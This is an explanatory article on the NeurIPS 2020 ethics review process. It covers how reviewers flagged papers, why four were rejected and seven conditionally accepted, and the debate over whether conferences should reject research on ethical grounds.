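# The NeurIPS 2020 ethics review: how papers were flagged and why four were rejected

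## How a paper was flagged and sent to ethics reviewers

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a yearly machine learning conference, added an ethics review to its peer review process in 2020. Reviewers who judged submissions on scientific merit could also flag a paper for ethical concerns, and people with expertise in ethics then assessed some of the flagged papers. Of the thirteen papers they assessed, the conference rejected four and accepted seven on conditions.

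The thirteen papers were among the 9,467 submissions that NeurIPS (2020) reported in its fact sheet for the 2020 meeting. The conference accepted 1,898 of these submissions, about one in five. According to Synced (2020), an AI news site, 184 were removed early because their authors withdrew them or because they broke rules such as those on anonymity and length. The conference rejected another 11 percent as "desk rejects", before any full review. Reviewers could raise ethical concerns only about the remaining 8,186 papers.

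Technical reviewers, who judged the scientific merit of submissions, usually took four to six papers each. Area chairs each oversaw about 20 submissions, led the discussion among the reviewers and recommended decisions. Under NeurIPS's *AC & SAC Guidelines* (2020), each senior area chair supervised around seven area chairs, or about 140 papers. Four program chairs (Hsuan-Tien Lin, Maria-Florina Balcan, Raia Hadsell and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato) ran the process and finalized decisions with the senior area chairs. Whoever first raised an ethical concern did not know who had written the paper, because technical reviewers and area chairs could not see the names. Senior area chairs and program chairs could see them once the desk rejects were over.

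NeurIPS listed Iason Gabriel of the AI company DeepMind on its organizing committee as Ethics Advisor. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, written by the organizers of that review (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021), describes the 2020 process as a pilot that Gabriel chaired.

### A proposal from 2018

The idea of judging social consequences in peer review was already two years old in 2020. Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) wrote in *It's Time to Do Something* that computing papers and grant proposals advertise the expected benefits of the work and leave out the harms, as if medical researchers reported what a treatment cures and never its side effects. They proposed a small change to the reviewer's job, first put online in March 2018, in which reviewers would insist that authors discuss every reasonable impact of their work, good and bad, and support the discussion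 with references. They suggested press coverage as a rough test of "reasonable". If the media had reported widely on a harm relevant to the paper, the authors should address it.

They also considered work whose harms outweigh its benefits even after allowing for future laws and countermeasures. They argued that reviewers should be very critical of grant proposals for such work, because taxpayers have no reason to fund research that hurts them. They thought conferences should still publish such papers, and the research community should hold their authors to account through hiring, tenure and promotion.

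NeurIPS referred its authors to this proposal for guidance, but it went further than Hecht and colleagues had asked by giving itself the power to reject any submission on ethical grounds. This power had narrower precedents elsewhere in computing. In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) name several computer networking conferences, including SIGCOMM, that reserve the right to judge the ethics of research involving users or their data.

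### Two grounds for rejection and a yes-or-no question

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) warned that the organizers might reject a submission for ethical reasons "regardless of scientific quality or contribution". It gave two grounds: methods, applications or data that "create or reinforce unfair bias", and those with "a primary purpose of harm or injury".

Unfair bias depends on effect, so a hiring tool that marks down women falls under that ground even if its makers meant well. Harm or injury counts only when it is the primary purpose, so a paper on generating realistic faces would not qualify merely because a fraudster could misuse the method. NeurIPS introduced both grounds with the word "including", so the list was not exhaustive. Missing consent or a breach of privacy could presumably count too, but the call gave no guidance on what else would qualify.

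Technical reviewers saw the same wording on the review form, which NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) reproduce item by item. Question 11 asked whether the authors had adequately addressed the broader impact of their work (yes, no or only partially). Question 12 asked whether the submission raised potential ethical concerns, repeated the two grounds from the call, and took a yes or no with a brief explanation. A "yes" to question 12 counted as an ethics flag. The bar was low because the concern only had to be "potential", and NeurIPS told reviewers that their duty was to flag papers that "might need" the additional step. A reviewer who flagged a paper was asking for a second opinion and did not have to show that anyone had done wrong.

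Reviewers were supposed to give each paper an overall score from 1 to 10 that did not depend on whether they flagged it. A reviewer who found a paper technically excellent but its application repellent should therefore give it an 8, a clear accept, and flag it. If she gave it a 4 to register her disapproval, the area chair would see a mediocre paper, and nobody could tell afterwards that her objection was ethical. Keeping the score separate from the flag protected authors from having their technical scores lowered by the ethical judgments of untrained reviewers. It also kept strong but troubling papers under consideration long enough for someone with relevant training to read them. It was impossible to tell from the scores alone whether reviewers followed the rule.

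### The flag and the broader impact statement

*Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* (Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues, 2020), the description of a workshop at that year's meeting, treats the flag and the broader impact statement, both new in 2020, as separate mechanisms of ethical oversight. Authors wrote the statement as a section of their submission, covering the ethical aspects and future social consequences of their work, both positive and negative. It did not count towards the eight-page limit, and if the work was very theoretical, authors could write that the statement was not applicable. NeurIPS (2020) said in its answers to authors' frequent questions that a paper could not be rejected solely because of this section.

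Reactions to the requirement were mixed from the start. VentureBeat (2020), a technology news site, reported in February that Roger Grosse of the Vector Institute in Toronto expected it to trivialize important issues. Deborah Raji, then at the AI Now Institute in New York, thought making researchers take the time would make them more reflective.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) examined the broader impact statements from all 1,898 accepted papers and found an average length of 169 words. About 10 percent of papers effectively opted out, including 25 percent of theory papers but only 1 percent of papers on the social aspects of machine learning. The shortest statements read "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, ran to 4,337 words. Ashurst and colleagues point out that authors had few incentives to engage deeply and no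 standard of quality to meet. Their data cover only accepted papers, so they cannot show whether the statements in rejected papers were any worse.

A paper could have a poor broader impact statement without being flagged for ethics review. For example, a hypothetical paper on a faster algorithm for a standard regression problem might include only one line on broader impact, a claim that the work will benefit society. A technical reviewer could answer "no" to question 11, because that line is uninformative, and "no" to question 12, because the algorithm is harmless. The paper would not go to ethics reviewers, and it could not be rejected for the poor statement alone.

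A paper might describe software that lets a small drone pick a person out of a crowd and strike him, and include two thoughtful pages on misuse, the laws of war and possible safeguards. A reviewer can answer "yes" to question 11 but should also answer "yes" to question 12, because the work is meant to injure people. NeurIPS may then reject the paper even if the science is good and the statement is candid.

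These rules give authors an incentive to be vague about harms, because describing a harm in detail gives the reviewer a reason to flag the paper that a vague description may not. No evidence shows that candour affected which papers were flagged in 2020.

Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) write in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds until 2021. The call for papers and the four rejections in 2020 contradict this. The most likely explanation is that they mistook the rule about the impact statement for a rule about ethics in general.

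### From the July reviews to the September decision

The drone paper, for example, was due by June 5. From June 12, area chairs picked out submissions they thought were very likely to fail, and senior area chairs checked those choices by July 2. If the paper passed this screening, its technical reviewers wrote their reviews between July 6 and July 24, when any of them could flag it.

From August 7 to August 13, authors could read the initial reviews and submit a one-page response, without external links to extra material or a revised version of the paper. They could probably see the ethics flag in question 12, since the review form had a separate box for comments that reviewers wanted to keep from them, which suggests that the other answers were visible. If so, they had one page to defend both their experiments and their ethics.

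After the response period closed, NeurIPS hid the reviews from authors until it released the decisions, so that reviewers could update their reviews. The area chair and the technical reviewers discussed the paper from August 14 to August 24. Area chairs made initial decisions with their senior area chairs by September 3, and the program chairs and senior area chairs finalized them between September 4 and 17. Authors heard the result on September 25. The final version of an accepted paper was due on October 22, which gave authors less than four weeks to make any changes the conference demanded.

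The published timetable does not list the ethics review. It must have taken place between the first flags in July and the notification in September, more likely late than early if the organizers waited to see which papers were technically strong. In the call for papers, the program chairs reserved the right to request additional reviews after the author response period. An ethics review requested then would have come after the authors' only scheduled chance to respond.

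### Which flagged papers went on

A flag alone did not send a paper to ethics reviewers, and accounts differ slightly on what else was required. According to the *Reviewer Guidelines*, ethics reviewers would examine a flagged paper "if the AC [area chair] also shares this concern". An area chair, who was not required to have any training in ethics, could therefore stop a flag alone. But the duties that NeurIPS set out for area chairs, from helping to recruit reviewers to writing up the reasons for each decision, do not include handling flags, so an area chair who read only those instructions would not have known about this role.

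Michael Littman, one of the conference's communications chairs, had described the process differently in an email to VentureBeat in February, months before the first submission. He said technical reviewers and area chairs would judge only technical contributions. A flagged paper would go to a second set of reviewers with expertise in ethics and machine learning, and its acceptance would also be "contingent on the positive assessment" of that group. He did not mention any need for the area chair to agree. But Littman was describing a plan, and at least one part of it changed. He expected impact statements to appear only in the final versions of papers, but NeurIPS later required them in the version for review. Where his email and the *Reviewer Guidelines* differ, the guidelines are better evidence of what reviewers were told to do.

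Prunkl and colleagues report that a flagged paper went to the ethics reviewers, whom they call "ethics advisers", only if it also had strong technical reviews. Their account is second-hand, since it summarizes the program chairs' analysis of the reviewing process. Bengio and colleagues support it. They assigned ethics reviewers to every flagged paper in 2021, whatever its chances on technical grounds, and describe this as a change from the year before.

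A paper probably needed both the area chair's agreement and strong technical reviews to reach the ethics reviewers, since the area chair could see both the flag and the scores. However, there is no confirmation that area chairs used their veto in practice. Littman's description is consistent with the technical filter if he meant that the ethics review was a second hurdle for papers already on course for acceptance, but not if he meant literally that every flagged paper would get one. His description also conflicts with the *Reviewer Guidelines* on the role of area chairs, whom he confined to technical matters.

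His phrase about a positive assessment implies that the ethics reviewers could block a paper, but under the timetable the program chairs and senior area chairs made the final decisions. It is unclear whose view prevailed when an ethics reviewer objected and the chairs did not.

Because of the technical filter, a weak paper with a flag could get an ordinary rejection without any expert assessing the ethical concern. Its authors could then submit the same project to another conference knowing no more about the concern. Thirteen papers passed the filter, but the number that worried a reviewer may be far larger.

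The 2020 rules and the summary by Prunkl and colleagues also leave open what counted as a strong technical review, how many ethics reviewers read each paper, whether anyone looked again at a flag that the area chair did not share, and whether authors could respond to an ethics review. Authors could respond in 2021, according to Bengio and colleagues, but the 2020 timetable gave them no opportunity to do so. The conference's public files would not settle the matter for the rejected papers, because NeurIPS promised in its call for papers to publish reviews and author responses only for accepted submissions.

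## The thirteen papers reviewed: four rejections and seven conditional acceptances

Prunkl and colleagues summarize what the 2020 program chairs' published analysis of their reviewing process said about ethics. According to their summary, NeurIPS sent 13 papers to ethics reviewers, rejected four and conditionally accepted seven. The chairs also praised the quality of the ethics reviewers' assessments, although they had run the process themselves.

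VentureBeat also reported the four rejections in December 2020, at the end of the conference week. It said the papers were rejected on "ethical grounds", whereas Prunkl and colleagues write only that NeurIPS rejected them. It attributed the rejections to "reviewers", though the program chairs and senior area chairs made the final decisions. It did not name a source for the number. If the number came from the organizers, both reports rest on the same count and their agreement confirms little.

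| Outcome | Papers | Share of the 13 | Share of all 9,467 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 4 | 31% | 0.04% |
| Accepted on conditions | 7 | 54% | 0.07% |
| Not reported | 2 | 15% | 0.02% |
| Sent to ethics reviewers | 13 | 100% | 0.14% |

Ethics reviewers therefore saw about one submission in 730, and NeurIPS rejected about one in 2,400 after their review. Prunkl and colleagues mention "over 11,000 submissions" elsewhere in their article, but the official figure is 9,467. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, by the following year's program chairs (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021), puts the 2020 total at over 9,400 full papers. The higher figure may include abstracts, which authors had to register shortly before the paper deadline. The discrepancy matters little here, since 13 out of 11,000 is still only 0.12 percent.

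These percentages understate how common the review was among the papers it could affect, because only papers with strong technical reviews went forward to an ethics reviewer. A better comparison is with papers on course for acceptance. NeurIPS accepted 1,898 papers, and if the pool of strong papers was about that size, ethics reviewers saw roughly 0.7 percent of it and the conference rejected 0.2 percent on ethical grounds. The true pool was probably somewhat larger, because good reviews did not guarantee a place. The share was small either way, and Prunkl and colleagues report that rejections on ethical grounds are also rare at the networking conferences that judge the ethics of research on users.

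The 31 percent is fragile because it rests on so few papers. One different decision would have moved it by almost eight percentage points.

### Two papers without a reported outcome

The four rejections and seven conditional acceptances account for eleven of the thirteen papers, and Prunkl and colleagues do not give the outcome of the other two. The ethics reviewers may have found nothing wrong with them, so NeurIPS could have accepted them without conditions. The chairs may also have rejected them later for technical reasons. Withdrawal by the authors is possible too, but it fits the figures less well. NeurIPS told authors that its statistics would count a paper as "rejected" if they withdrew it after seeing the reviews. If the chairs followed that rule here, two late withdrawals would have raised the number of rejections to six.

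The four rejections and seven conditional acceptances leave two papers unaccounted for, so NeurIPS accepted between seven and nine of the thirteen.

### What the number 13 counts

The 13 papers are those that passed the filters between a flag and an ethics review, so their number does not show how often technical reviewers raised concerns. For example, if reviewers flagged 1 percent of the 8,186 papers that survived the early screening, or about 80, roughly one flagged paper in six would have reached an ethics reviewer. If they flagged 3 percent, or about 250, it would have been roughly one in nineteen.

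The figures below are minimums. Technical reviewers flagged at least 13 papers, or 0.16 percent of those they could have flagged. Prunkl and colleagues, VentureBeat, Beygelzimer and colleagues, and Bengio and colleagues do not give the total number flagged. Bengio and colleagues report that reviewers flagged 265 papers in 2021, but NeurIPS had changed the review form by then, so that number cannot be used as the 2020 total.

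NeurIPS rejected four of the thirteen papers that experts assessed, or 31 percent, on ethical grounds. The share among all flagged papers is lower if technical reviewers flagged any others.

### Two kinds of condition

Prunkl and colleagues mention two kinds of change required for the seven conditional acceptances: revising the broader impact section and removing problematic datasets. They do not say how many papers received each condition, or whether any received both.

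Revising the broader impact section took little work, since every final version had to contain one anyway. For example, a hypothetical paper on recognizing people by the way they walk might mention finding lost children but not tracking protesters. The authors could meet the condition by discussing the tracking, and perhaps ways to limit it, without changing the method or results.

This condition fits poorly with NeurIPS's promise not to reject a paper solely because of its broader impact section, since an author who refused to revise that section would presumably have lost the acceptance. The chairs could reply that they were concerned about the research and wanted a fuller statement to address it, but the author would still have lost the place over a few paragraphs.

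A paper that tests a method on four datasets can drop one and rest its conclusions on the other three, but one that depends entirely on a single collection of photographs taken without consent needs new data and new experiments, which may produce different results. The technical reviewers would have scored the old results. Prunkl and colleagues do not mention whether anyone checked the new ones, or what made a dataset "problematic".

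Authors sometimes use a dubious dataset out of habit. In the 2021 reviews that Liu and colleagues studied, one group agreed to replace a collection of tiny images that its creators had withdrawn, saying they had used it only because an earlier paper had.

Authors had little time to make these revisions. NeurIPS called the October 22 deadline for final versions "firm" and allowed only minor changes after the conference, such as fixing typos or adding references. Authors who had to rerun experiments could not count on finishing them later.

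Timing also limited what the conference could ask for. Prunkl and colleagues compare the NeurIPS requirement with institutional review boards, which approve research on human subjects before it begins. A board can tell researchers to get consent before they photograph anyone. Conference reviewers see the work after it is finished, so they can only ask researchers to remove the photographs or discuss the problem more openly.

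It is unclear whether all seven papers met their conditions, so these decisions are best read as offers of acceptance. Bengio and colleagues report that all eight papers NeurIPS conditionally accepted in 2021 eventually met theirs, but there is no equivalent statement for 2020.

### What makes a rejection ethical

A rejection on ethical grounds is a refusal to accept a paper because of its methods, data or applications, whatever its scientific merit. One test is whether the conference would have accepted the paper if nobody had raised the ethical concern. A paper with a broken proof and a repellent application would have been rejected anyway, so its rejection is technical even if every reviewer disliked the application. The four papers probably pass this test, since they had strong technical reviews, but NeurIPS accepted only about one submission in five, so some of them might have narrowly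 missed acceptance anyway.

A conditionally accepted paper can also fail, but only if its authors cannot or will not do what the conference has asked. An outright rejection gives them no such choice, though it does not necessarily mean that the research could not be fixed. In the only such rejection in 2021, the chairs thought the authors could not make the necessary changes in time. The same may have been true of some of the four papers rejected in 2020, or the chairs may have objected to what the papers were for, which no revision could have fixed.

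In its call for papers, NeurIPS reserved the right to reject every submission from authors who sent the same work to two places at once. Such a rejection would be a punishment for breaking the conference's rules, separate from any concern about the research itself, which could be entirely harmless.

### The claim that NeurIPS could not do this in 2020

Liu and colleagues state that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds in 2020 and that this became possible in 2021. They cite the post by Beygelzimer and colleagues, but it describes no such limit in 2020. According to the post, NeurIPS introduced its ethics review that year, along with the broader impact statement, and ethics reviews would "continue". The post adds that the program chairs may reject papers on ethical grounds "in extreme cases", which a reader who did not know the earlier rules could mistake for a new power.

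The call for papers and the four rejections contradict the claim. Even if all four papers also had technical weaknesses, and so were not rejected solely on ethical grounds, NeurIPS would still have had the power to reject a paper on those grounds alone.

The error most likely comes from the rule on impact statements. A paper could not be rejected for a poorly written statement, but it could still be rejected if the chairs found the research unacceptable.

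Beygelzimer and colleagues set out the division of authority more clearly than the 2020 rules had. Ethics reviewers could comment but not reject papers, authors could respond, and the program chairs decided on rejections. This arguably gave ethics reviewers less power than the arrangement Michael Littman, the communications chair, had described to VentureBeat, in which a flagged paper needed their approval. Anyone who relies on Liu and colleagues for the history would get the direction of this change wrong and mistake the one rejection in 2021 for the first.

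### What outsiders can learn about the four papers

None of these sources gives the titles, authors or subjects of the four rejected papers, or explains why NeurIPS rejected each one. The reason could have been unfair bias, a harmful purpose, or something that the call did not list.

The reasons for the four rejections are not public because NeurIPS promised in its call for papers to publish reviews only for accepted submissions. The same limit applied to meta-reviews, in which area chairs explain their recommendations. Reviewers and chairs would remain anonymous. NeurIPS told reviewers more loosely that reviews and meta-reviews "will be made public", without mentioning acceptance. A technical reviewer who read only those instructions might have expected her comments on a rejected paper to be published. The call is more specific, and authors would have relied on it when they submitted.

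Even the seven conditional acceptances may be hard to study. If the authors met their conditions, the technical reviews should be public, but NeurIPS did not mention ethics reviews among the documents it would publish. Readers could therefore see the final paper and its scores but not the ethics review that led to the changes.

There is a fair case for keeping rejected papers private, because their authors usually want to submit them elsewhere and a public finding that the work was unethical would follow them. They also had no scheduled chance to answer the ethics reviewers. But privacy prevents outsiders from checking whether the four rejected papers were worse than the seven conditionally accepted ones, or whether the chairs applied the same standard to each. Prunkl and colleagues warn that researchers may suspect bias or politics behind the decisions of an opaque procedure and come to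 resist it.

Bengio and colleagues based the list of ethical issues on the 2021 review form partly on common issues from 2020, so it offers an indirect clue about the concerns raised that year. The list includes discrimination, privacy, legal compliance, harmful applications and poor research practice. But they also drew on their own expectations, and they do not connect any item with a particular paper or decision, so the list cannot show why NeurIPS rejected the four papers.

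In 2021, authors could choose to make the reviews of their rejected papers public. According to Liu and colleagues, the ethics reviews of 215 rejected papers from that year are still private.

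## Should a conference reject papers on ethical grounds?

NeurIPS and Hecht and colleagues both wanted peer reviewers to consider the consequences of research, but they gave reviewers almost opposite powers. Hecht and colleagues would publish a paper that does more harm than good, provided its authors are open about the harm. They would reject a paper that leaves out foreseeable harms, and they expected many papers on health technology to fail for that reason. NeurIPS could reject a paper because of the research itself, as it did with four. Defenders of the NeurIPS rule have to show both that research can do harm and that rejecting the paper is the right response.

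### The case for rejection

Those who favor rejecting papers on ethical grounds argue that publication at a major conference gives research legitimacy and reach, that some harms are foreseeable from the paper, and that computer science has few other checks.

The first premise is well supported. An opinion piece in Inside Higher Ed describes the top machine learning conferences as the most prestigious places to publish in AI, and VentureBeat's *NeurIPS 2020 and the hope for change* (2020) calls NeurIPS the largest annual gathering of AI researchers in the world. But a rejection only partly limits a paper's reach, because authors can post it online or send it to another conference. Hecht and colleagues knew that journalists cover unreviewed papers. They asked the technology press to question researchers about harms, and some of them wanted reporters to ignore unreviewed papers altogether. A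 rejection mainly withholds the conference's endorsement. That may be reason enough for organizers who do not want their conference's name on a weapon, though a rejection will rarely prevent the weapon from being built.

Hecht and colleagues argue that researchers could have predicted many harms with reasonable certainty. For example, they say it was obvious years in advance that driverless vehicles could disrupt the job market. They add that researchers already make predictions whenever they advertise the benefits of their work, so uncertainty is a poor excuse for leaving out the harms.

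Prunkl and colleagues are more doubtful. They say the uses of foundational research are notoriously difficult to foresee, and the effects of those uses on society harder still, even for specialists. They describe an experiment in which nanoscience researchers applying for British grants had to list the environmental, health and societal risks of their projects. Very few mentioned environmental impacts and none mentioned future societal ones. Most wrote about minor risks such as laboratory safety, and in interviews they said they had lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines. This suggests that untrained researchers overlook harms, which is a reason to use ethics reviewers. It does not show that the harms are unforeseeable. The premise also requires only that some harms are foreseeable, and they are easy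 to foresee when a paper announces a harmful application.

The third premise is roughly true. Institutional review boards have historically been rare in computer science, according to Prunkl and colleagues. They also look at effects on the people in a study, not on others whom the finished technology may hurt. Funders ask about impact earlier, but their wording tends to invite applicants to list benefits. Regulators often act long after a technology appears. Companies could check their own research, but they have a commercial interest in playing down the risks.

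Even if all three premises hold, a conference could still publish the paper with a warning. SIGCOMM, a computer networking conference, did this in 2015 with a study of internet censorship. The researchers had used the browsers of thousands of people around the world, without telling them, to test which websites were accessible. After long debates, the program committee published the paper with a statement about the ethical controversy at the top. Publishing with a warning lets others scrutinize the findings, but it also gives the authors credit for a major publication.

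Hecht and colleagues would leave the penalty to hiring and promotion committees. Those committees would have to make the same ethical judgment, probably years later and without an ethics reviewer's help. Rejection lets people with relevant training judge one paper at a time. This is the best argument for rejecting papers on ethical grounds, but its strength depends on how well those people judge.

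### Ideological bias

Pedro Domingos, a retired computer science professor at the University of Washington, protested on Twitter in December 2020 that NeurIPS was rejecting papers after ethics reviews. "How do we guard against ideological biases in such reviews?" he asked, according to the technology news site GeekWire. He also asked since when scientific conferences policed ethics. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led work on responsible AI at the consulting firm Accenture, replied that people like him lacked the humility to admit they had no skills in qualitative work. She wrote that qualitative methods have rigor and that ethical assessment "can be generalizable and sustainable."

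Her reply addresses only part of the objection. Domingos had asked about safeguards, and a particular group of reviewers can lean one way even if ethical assessment can be rigorous in general. The argument soon moved on to the conference's name change and AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru's departure from Google, and the leaders of Domingos's former department publicly criticized his conduct. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, called it "absolutely essential" to consider the ethical impact of AI research, but found it hard to dispute what Domingos said about online attacks.

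Domingos made his case at more length in an essay for The Spectator, *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (2020). He argued that machine learning algorithms have no concept of race or gender and can no more be racist than the formula y = ax + b. In his view, "debiasing" them therefore means adding a bias in favour of certain groups, for instance by rejecting qualified applicants for credit cards so that equal numbers of men and women are accepted. When he quoted the call for papers, he included the ground about unfair bias and left out the one about harm or injury. His argument does not apply to the second ground, because objecting to a machine designed to hurt people does not depend on whether algorithms can be biased.

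In *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2020) replied to Domingos that if x is biased, ax + b will be biased too. Suppose x is a person's number of recorded arrests, and heavy policing gives the residents of one district two extra arrests each for the same behaviour. If a is 3, the formula adds six points to their risk scores. Domingos had conceded that data can be biased, but Gelman thought he was too confident that existing systems were free of the problem. Gelman also thought Domingos was half right, because bias depends on the setting and attempts to remove it can make things worse.

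A commenter on Gelman's post raised a harder problem, the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. One definition of fairness requires a given score to mean the same chance of reoffending in every group. Another requires people who go on to reoffend to have the same average score in every group, and likewise people who do not. If the groups reoffend at different rates, no realistic tool can satisfy both definitions. A reviewer judging whether such a tool has "unfair bias" has to choose between them, though reasonable people disagree about which is right, and her politics may well affect the choice.

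Greene, Dhurandhar and Shmueli (2022), in *Atomist or Holist?*, trace the disagreement to two views of science. "Atomists" separate facts from values and let policymakers decide how to use research. "Holists" think facts and values are inseparable and that researchers owe society a duty of care. Greene and colleagues warn that without moral consensus, researchers may dispute the legitimacy of any publication decision that includes an ethical judgment.

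One reply is that publishing everything is also a choice that affects other people. A more practical one is to recruit a wider range of judges, as NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, did in 2021. Its ethics committee chairs report in *NAACL Ethics Review Process Report-Back* that it recruited 38 ethics reviewers from 22 countries to bring in different cultural perspectives. This answers Domingos's question better than Chowdhury did, although people who study the social impact of AI may share a political outlook wherever they live. At NeurIPS, Bengio and colleagues said the 2021 review was meant to be "educational, not prohibitive" and that they did not aim to police submissions, but the program chairs kept the power to reject papers.

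Domingos offered no evidence that ideology had influenced any of the four rejections. Such evidence would have been hard to find because NeurIPS had not published its reasons.

### Unclear rules and undisclosed reasons

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, wanted researchers to think harder about the downsides of what they build, but found the new rules confusing. In *The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment* (2020), a post on Gelman's blog, she compared piecing the rules together from the official pages to doing a puzzle.

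Hullman was most concerned that a thoughtful impact statement could count against its author by alerting a reviewer to a danger that the ethics reviewers then objected to. NeurIPS could still say that it had not rejected the paper solely because of the statement, even though the statement had led to the objection. She concluded that an author who knew of a risk the reviewers were likely to miss would be slightly safer not mentioning it.

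Nobody has shown that authors acted on this incentive, but one could look for signs of it. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) grouped their findings from a sample of the 2020 statements partly by how specific and certain authors were about consequences. If authors had learned to keep quiet about harms, later statements should be vaguer about harms than about benefits.

Hullman also thought the organizers sent mixed messages about the purpose of the statements. They mostly presented reflection as valuable in itself, but some speakers at the conference seemed to want disclosure so that others could decide which technologies researchers should pursue. Authors would have reason to be frank if the purpose was reflection, but careful if it was disclosure. *Disentangling the Components of Ethical Research in Machine Learning* (Ashurst, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) argues more generally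 that when an ethics rule's aim is unclear, researchers struggle to comply and nobody can tell whether the rule works. Even Liu and colleagues, who studied the NeurIPS reviews closely, misread what the conference could do in 2020.

Prunkl and colleagues would respond by improving the system. They recommend that organizers explain the purpose of the impact statement, show how it affects the review, and set benchmarks so that different assessors reach similar conclusions. They would give authors example statements, training and access to ethics experts, and assessors their own criteria. They warn that authors will copy standard phrases if the guidance is too detailed. They also suggest prizes for good statements, public debate about the requirement, and published data on whether it works, including whether employers' interests seem to influence what authors mention. They would keep the requirement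 only if its benefits turn out to outweigh its drawbacks.

Most of these proposals concern the impact statement, but the ones on transparency and benchmarks also apply to rejections. NeurIPS could have published a one-sentence reason for each of the four rejections without naming the authors. Some people might still have recognized a paper, so it would have been sensible to ask the authors for consent.

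Clearer rules have limits, though. Prunkl and colleagues conclude from the SIGCOMM case that ethical oversight suffers when a research community has not yet agreed on its norms. NAACL's ethics committee chairs thought it fairly settled that researchers should pay crowdworkers fairly and report how they set the pay, but they found no such agreement on how to collect data from websites ethically. A conference can therefore write a precise rule about crowdworker pay, but it would have to take a side to write one about collecting website data.

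### Timing and competence

NAACL's experience is the most useful evidence on whether a conference can do this work, because the people who ran the process disagreed about it afterwards. Technical reviewers flagged 156 of 1,967 submissions. The ethics committee chairs removed those that needed no further review, mostly because the reviewer had flagged them without giving a reason, and sent 113 papers to two ethics reviewers each. For the 30 papers that were still candidates for acceptance on technical grounds, the chairs recommended accepting 11 as they were, accepting 15 on conditions, and rejecting four on ethical grounds.

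The program chairs, who made the final decisions, accepted seven papers conditionally, of which six got in and one was rejected. In NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*, they call the ethics review highly valuable but conclude that a conference committee is "not the best group" to ensure that research is ethical. They argue that a conference steps in too late and has no time for the months of revision that a review board can ask for. The chairs also felt that they lacked the time and expertise to judge whether researchers had complied with websites' terms of service. They would leave such questions to lawyers at the authors' institutions and accept an institution's approval as sufficient. For authors whose institutions have no review board, they suggested that the conference's parent association might set up a standing one.

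The ethics committee chairs agreed that researchers should think about ethics at the start of a project. They gave authors guidance a month before the deadline, which was too late to redesign most studies. But they saw the review as a way to improve research practice, and thought a punitive process would be counterproductive. They had ethics reviewers read even the papers with poor technical scores, so that rejected authors would also get advice they could use in their next project.

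The program chairs are right about timing, but their solution could miss dangerous projects. A review board that protects research subjects may have nothing to examine in a project that has no subjects, even if the product is dangerous. A weapons company's lawyers can confirm that its research is legal, but that does not settle whether a conference should publish it. Review boards are also not very consistent. Prunkl and colleagues cite several studies in which different boards reached different conclusions.

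Competence is a problem for conferences too. The same opinion piece in Inside Higher Ed criticizes AI conferences for using inexperienced reviewers, many of whom have never written a scientific paper. At NeurIPS, reviewers without ethical training decided which papers the experts might see. In describing a workshop at the 2020 meeting, Ashurst and colleagues acknowledged that good ethical deliberation may need other expertise and people from outside the field. Their program included a panel on ethical oversight in peer review with Iason Gabriel, who had led the NeurIPS ethics review; Brent Hecht, whose own proposal would have allowed harmful papers to be published; the philosopher Heather Douglas; and Sarah Brown of the University of Rhode Island. *Ethical oversight in the peer review process* (Brown, Douglas and colleagues, 2020) is about whether measures such as impact statements are effective.

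### Three test cases

Ashurst, Barocas and colleagues distinguish harms researchers cause while doing the research from harms that follow when somebody uses the results. This distinction helps show where the arguments for rejection are strong.

If researchers collected private messages without consent, the harm has already happened, so reviewers don't need to predict it. The charge of ideological bias is also weak, because consent is a long-standing principle of research on people. But the 2020 wording did not mention consent, so NeurIPS would have had to go beyond its two listed grounds to reject the study, unless the data also created unfair bias. In its guidelines for the following year, NeurIPS (2021) asked authors about personally identifiable information. *Ethics Review*, the outline by Raji, Isaac and colleagues of a later open discussion at the conference, still listed consent and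 privacy among the unanswered questions.

The NAACL program chairs would want a review board to catch such a study before it began. If none did, the organizers could demand new data, publish the paper with a warning as SIGCOMM did, or reject it. The ethics committee chairs point out that an ethics section cannot remedy a violation of privacy. Rejection seems reasonable here if the data are essential to the results, because publication would reward the authors for ignoring people's rights.

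The ground about harm or injury clearly covers a system built to injure people, such as targeting software for drones. The harm is foreseeable because the system is designed to cause it. Hecht and colleagues would still publish the paper if it described the harm honestly, and an atomist would leave the use of weapons to governments. The researchers might also argue that the system's primary purpose is to defend soldiers. Whether a reviewer accepts that will depend partly on her view of the military, so Domingos's question about ideology matters even here. Rejection would probably not stop an army from using the software, so the case for rejection depends on whether the conference should lend its prestige to such work.

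The case for rejection is weakest for a general method that others might misuse. An algorithm that follows moving objects through video could count migrating birds or track protesters. The 2020 wording would not normally cover it, because its primary purpose is not harm and it does not obviously create unfair bias unless it works worse for some groups of people. NeurIPS noted in the description of a panel on research ethics that real-world impact often comes from the combined progress of many papers, which makes it hard to blame any one of them. Hecht and colleagues would ask the authors to discuss the surveillance and suggest laws or technical safeguards against it. That seems better than rejection, but it depends on authors being candid despite the risk of being flagged.

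## Whether flags find the right papers and change research

A technical reviewer can flag a paper that raises no ethical problems, which wastes an ethics reviewer's time and worries the authors needlessly. If the reviewer misses a paper that does raise them, it may be published without any ethical check. Even a correct flag may achieve little if the authors carry on with the same research.

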